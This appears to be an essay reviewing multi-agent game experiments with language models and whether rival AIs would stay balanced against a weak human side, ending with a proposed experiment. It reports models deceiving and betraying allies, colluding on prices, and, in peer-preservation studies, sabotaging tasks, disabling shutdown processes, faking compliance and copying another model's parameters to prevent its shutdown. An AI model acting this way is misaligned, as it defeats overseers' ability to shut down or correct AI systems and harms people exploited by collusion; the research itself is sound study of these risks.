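So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950, makes lasting alliances impossible. Four players put coloured chips on piles, and a player whose chip matches the one below captures the pile. Players who run out have to beg for more. Only one player can win, and winning requires betraying an ally at some point.

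*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* covers 146 games among four models and another 605 in which a member of the public faced three AIs. Games among AIs lasted about 17 turns with three starting chips per player and about 55 with seven. The table shows how often each model won.

| Model | 3 chips | 5 chips | 7 chips | Against a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9% | 40% | 70% | 3.7% |
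| GPT-OSS 120B | 67% | 40% | 20% | 2.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 19% | 15% | 0% | 9.4% |

In this game, the strongest model won about two thirds of both the shortest and the longest games. Gemini did so partly by persuading others to leave chips with it for safekeeping, in what it called an "alliance bank", and then keeping them. If the weaker players had reliably combined against the strongest, the win rates would have been closer to 25 percent each. In the three-way duel, by contrast, the best shot did worse than the others.

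The AIs did even worse at stopping humans, who won 88 percent of their games. When an AI captured a pile, it used the capture against another AI 86 percent of the time. Random choices would have produced about 67 percent at the start, when two of its three opponents were AIs, and less as AIs dropped out. Kimi K2 even wrote in its private notes that players usually ally against whoever seems strongest.

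Like Simmel's third party, the humans benefited from their rivals' quarrels, but they also started with as many chips as anyone else and played much better. The result is therefore evidence against a standoff holding, because AIs that keep fighting each other while a human pulls ahead might do the same while another AI pulls ahead. The project didn't record who was leading at each capture, so its data can't test this directly.

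People finished only about a tenth of the games they opened. This probably didn't inflate the human win rate much, since nearly everyone who quit after starting to play did so before any player was eliminated. The write-up also concludes that mixed teams of AIs are harder to beat than copies of one model. Its best example is a team that held humans to a 60 percent win rate, but that team played only five games. Another mixed team played 226 games, and humans won 88 percent of them.

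Stronger models have caught up with people in a different game. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a simplified version of the conquest game Risk with four players and 12 territories. Each player secretly aims to control two of the map's four regions and sees only nearby territory. Players can make private, non-binding deals and can send troops to help an opponent. Forty people from one university played a total of 82 games, each with one person against three AIs.

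Humans won 41.5 percent of these games. When a mixture of six models took over the same starting positions, it won 22 percent, but the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6 percent. A player better than the rest could thus win far more than an equal share of 25 percent, so its opponents didn't fully offset its advantage.

Bargaining explains part of the difference. Humans promised troops to an opponent in about 6 of every 100 deals, while the mixture of AIs made 38 such promises per 100 deals. AIs that couldn't negotiate won 12 percent of their games, and those that could won 22 percent. Instructions to deceive when necessary raised the win rate to 33 percent.

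O'Neill and colleagues didn't measure whether players turned on the leader. Players might not have known who was leading, because their goals were secret and part of the map was hidden. The first player to reach its goal wins immediately, so the game can't produce a lasting standoff.

These games are also a poor guide to how humans would do now, because none included models as strong as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and humans always started on equal terms with the AIs.

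### Adding a third side

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a simpler game, without alliances, to test how readily AI systems attack. In each round, players choose at the same time to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst for a player, the outcomes are attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while someone else attacks. Each of four models played 20 games of each version, with copies of the same model playing all the sides.

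| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players, unknown number of rounds | 81% |
| Two players who can send public messages | 42.5% |
| Two players who know there are 10 rounds | 100% |

The last row agrees with the theory of the three-way duel, in which peace breaks down when the players know which round is last. Most attacks came well before the tenth round, though, because the models reasoned backward from the end and concluded that they should attack at once.

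Some of the rise with three players comes from having one more player who might attack. But Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-player version, and 30 percent of its three-player games ended in an attack. The extra player also seems to have made each player more likely to attack. GPT-5 was the most aggressive model, with attacks in 96 percent of its games across all versions.

This is weak evidence against the hope that having more rivals makes peace more likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect extra rivals to discourage attack because an attacker has to defeat them all. But in Chupilkin's game, an attack has no particular target and nobody is left to retaliate. The players are also equal, so there is no leader to oppose.

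Researchers can also ask a model what it would do about a rising power. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) has models choose among opposing it, joining it, leaving others to oppose it and seeking more power. The answers show which policy a model chooses for a state, but the model may act differently when its own victory is at stake.

### Rivals that keep prices high

Companies that sell the same product are rivals, but they all earn more if none undercuts the others, because customers then pay higher prices. Price-setting experiments are therefore a small test of whether rival AI systems will stop competing at a third party's expense.

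*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarizes work in which Fish and colleagues had language models set prices for competing firms over many rounds. The models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. Earlier experiments had found the same tendency in much simpler learning programs.

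Firms run by AI can also divide a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products and chose how much of each to make. The firms came to specialize in different products, although they couldn't communicate. A and B might similarly divide energy and hardware without discussing it, and humans would then lose the benefit of their competition.

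Such arrangements can break down when the firms differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences in patience undermine high prices, because the less patient firm has more to gain from undercutting. Suppose each of two firms earns 10 a round at high prices. A firm that undercuts earns 18 once, and then both earn 4 a round in a price war. If a firm values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, keeping prices high is worthwhile when:

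10/(1 − *d*) ≥ 18 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*)

This holds when *d* is at least 8/14, or about 0.57. Two firms with *d* = 0.9 can keep prices high, but if one has *d* = 0.5, it undercuts the other and the arrangement collapses. Humans who wanted AI systems to remain rivals would therefore prefer them to differ in patience. But AI systems that planned for the distant future might all be well above the threshold, in which case their differences wouldn't matter.

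The firms in these experiments can't destroy or absorb one another, so unlike A and B, they don't have to fear that a partner will use the peace to prepare an attack. The customers are only a formula that turns prices into sales, so they can't reward a firm for exposing the arrangement or threaten to shut it down.

Agents can also collude when only some of the players benefit. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), AI players in a card game could help one another covertly. The researchers looked for messages such as promises of loyalty, information about the players' own cards and suggestions about whom to eliminate. A card game has a fixed set of opponents and ends quickly, so it can't show whether such partnerships would last.

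### Protecting other AI systems

Brin's plan needs AI systems to report each other's misconduct. Some experiments have found them protecting each other instead, even from human instructions.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another AI, then gave it a task that would lead to that AI's shutdown. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one scenario in which a fictional company instructed Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

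All eight models sometimes protected the other AI without being asked. They introduced deliberate errors, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to comply or tried to copy the other model's parameters elsewhere. Rates reached 99 percent in some cases. Models protected cooperative partners more, but also protected ones they recognized as uncooperative.

A study from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford found a lower rate. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that researchers assigned AI agents to supervise another system and switch it off if necessary. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38 percent of cases, and one compared a shutdown that destroyed the other system's memory to murder. They didn't interfere in the other 62 percent, so humans could still get some use out of such supervisors.

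The reasons for peer preservation are uncertain. In Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that models may be copying human patterns of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or something like solidarity. The reason would matter in a standoff, because an AI that avoided harming anyone might spare humans too, while solidarity among AIs would make a joint attack on humans easier.

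*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models for signs that they take other models' interests into account. The seven settings included directing subordinate agents and running experiments on other models. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most concern, followed by Kimi K3. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than other models.

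In So Long Sucker, four copies of Gemini 3 Flash took turns peacefully and never used the alliance bank that Gemini had used against weaker models. If much stronger systems still favoured models from their own family, humans would find it easier to keep A and B from allying when the two came from different developers.

Cassel and colleagues point out that concern for other models could encourage useful cooperation but could also make misaligned agents more likely to work together. They can't tell whether apparent concern comes from caring about the other model. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports that in related cases documented by METR, which tests AI systems, some agents gave up their own chance of completing a task to benefit the group.

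These results are hard to apply to A and B mainly because the protected AI usually wasn't competing with its protector. A model that protects another at no loss to itself might behave differently if the other's shutdown would double its own hardware. A fair test of Brin's plan would reward the supervisor with that hardware for an accurate report and penalize it for a false one.

### A more direct experiment

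No published game combines AI rivals that grow stronger with a weak human who tries to keep them level. An experiment could do so with fairly simple rules:

1. Three AIs from different developers start with 30 units of strength each, and a human team has 10.
2. Each AI's strength grows by 5 percent a round, while the human team's stays the same.
3. AIs can attack one another or the humans, and a successful attacker takes units from its target.
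4. In each round, the humans can lend their strength to any AI or withdraw it.
5. Everyone can negotiate in private, and AIs can pool their units permanently.
6. Players earn points in every round for what they hold. No rule requires a winner, and nobody knows when the game will end.

The human share would fall from 10 percent to about 5 percent after 14 rounds and about 1 percent after 47. The researchers could then see whether the contest lasts after human help stops mattering, and whether the AIs still leave the humans anything.

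Researchers could run the same contest without humans for comparison, since the AIs might balance one another anyway. They could also replace the human team with a program that always helps the weakest AI. If the program kept the contest going and people didn't, the problem would be human judgement or persuasion by the AIs. If the program failed too, the human team would probably be too weak. Researchers could also vary whether the AIs are copies of one model, whether they can talk in private and how much an advantage raises the chance of winning.

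In the experiment, opposing the leader should set a player back. lechmazur's *Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark* describes a three-player race in which players talk publicly and then secretly choose to move one, three or five steps. Players who choose the same number don't move. A player can therefore block the leader by matching its move, but both lose a turn and the third player gains on both. Without a setback of this kind, the experiment would leave out the main reason threatened states let others do the fighting.

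The experiment would need about 93 games of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that human help raised the share of undecided contests from 50 to 70 percent. Small risks are harder to measure. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, even 300 crises in a row without a failure would only just rule out a failure rate of 1 percent per crisis, and that rate would be far too high for a permanent standoff.

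The AIs would still be pursuing goals the researchers had assigned, and might behave differently because they recognized that they were in a game. A failed standoff would therefore be easier to interpret than a successful one. If humans couldn't keep the contest undecided when they could see everyone's strength and had unlimited time to respond, they would be unlikely to do better against A and B.
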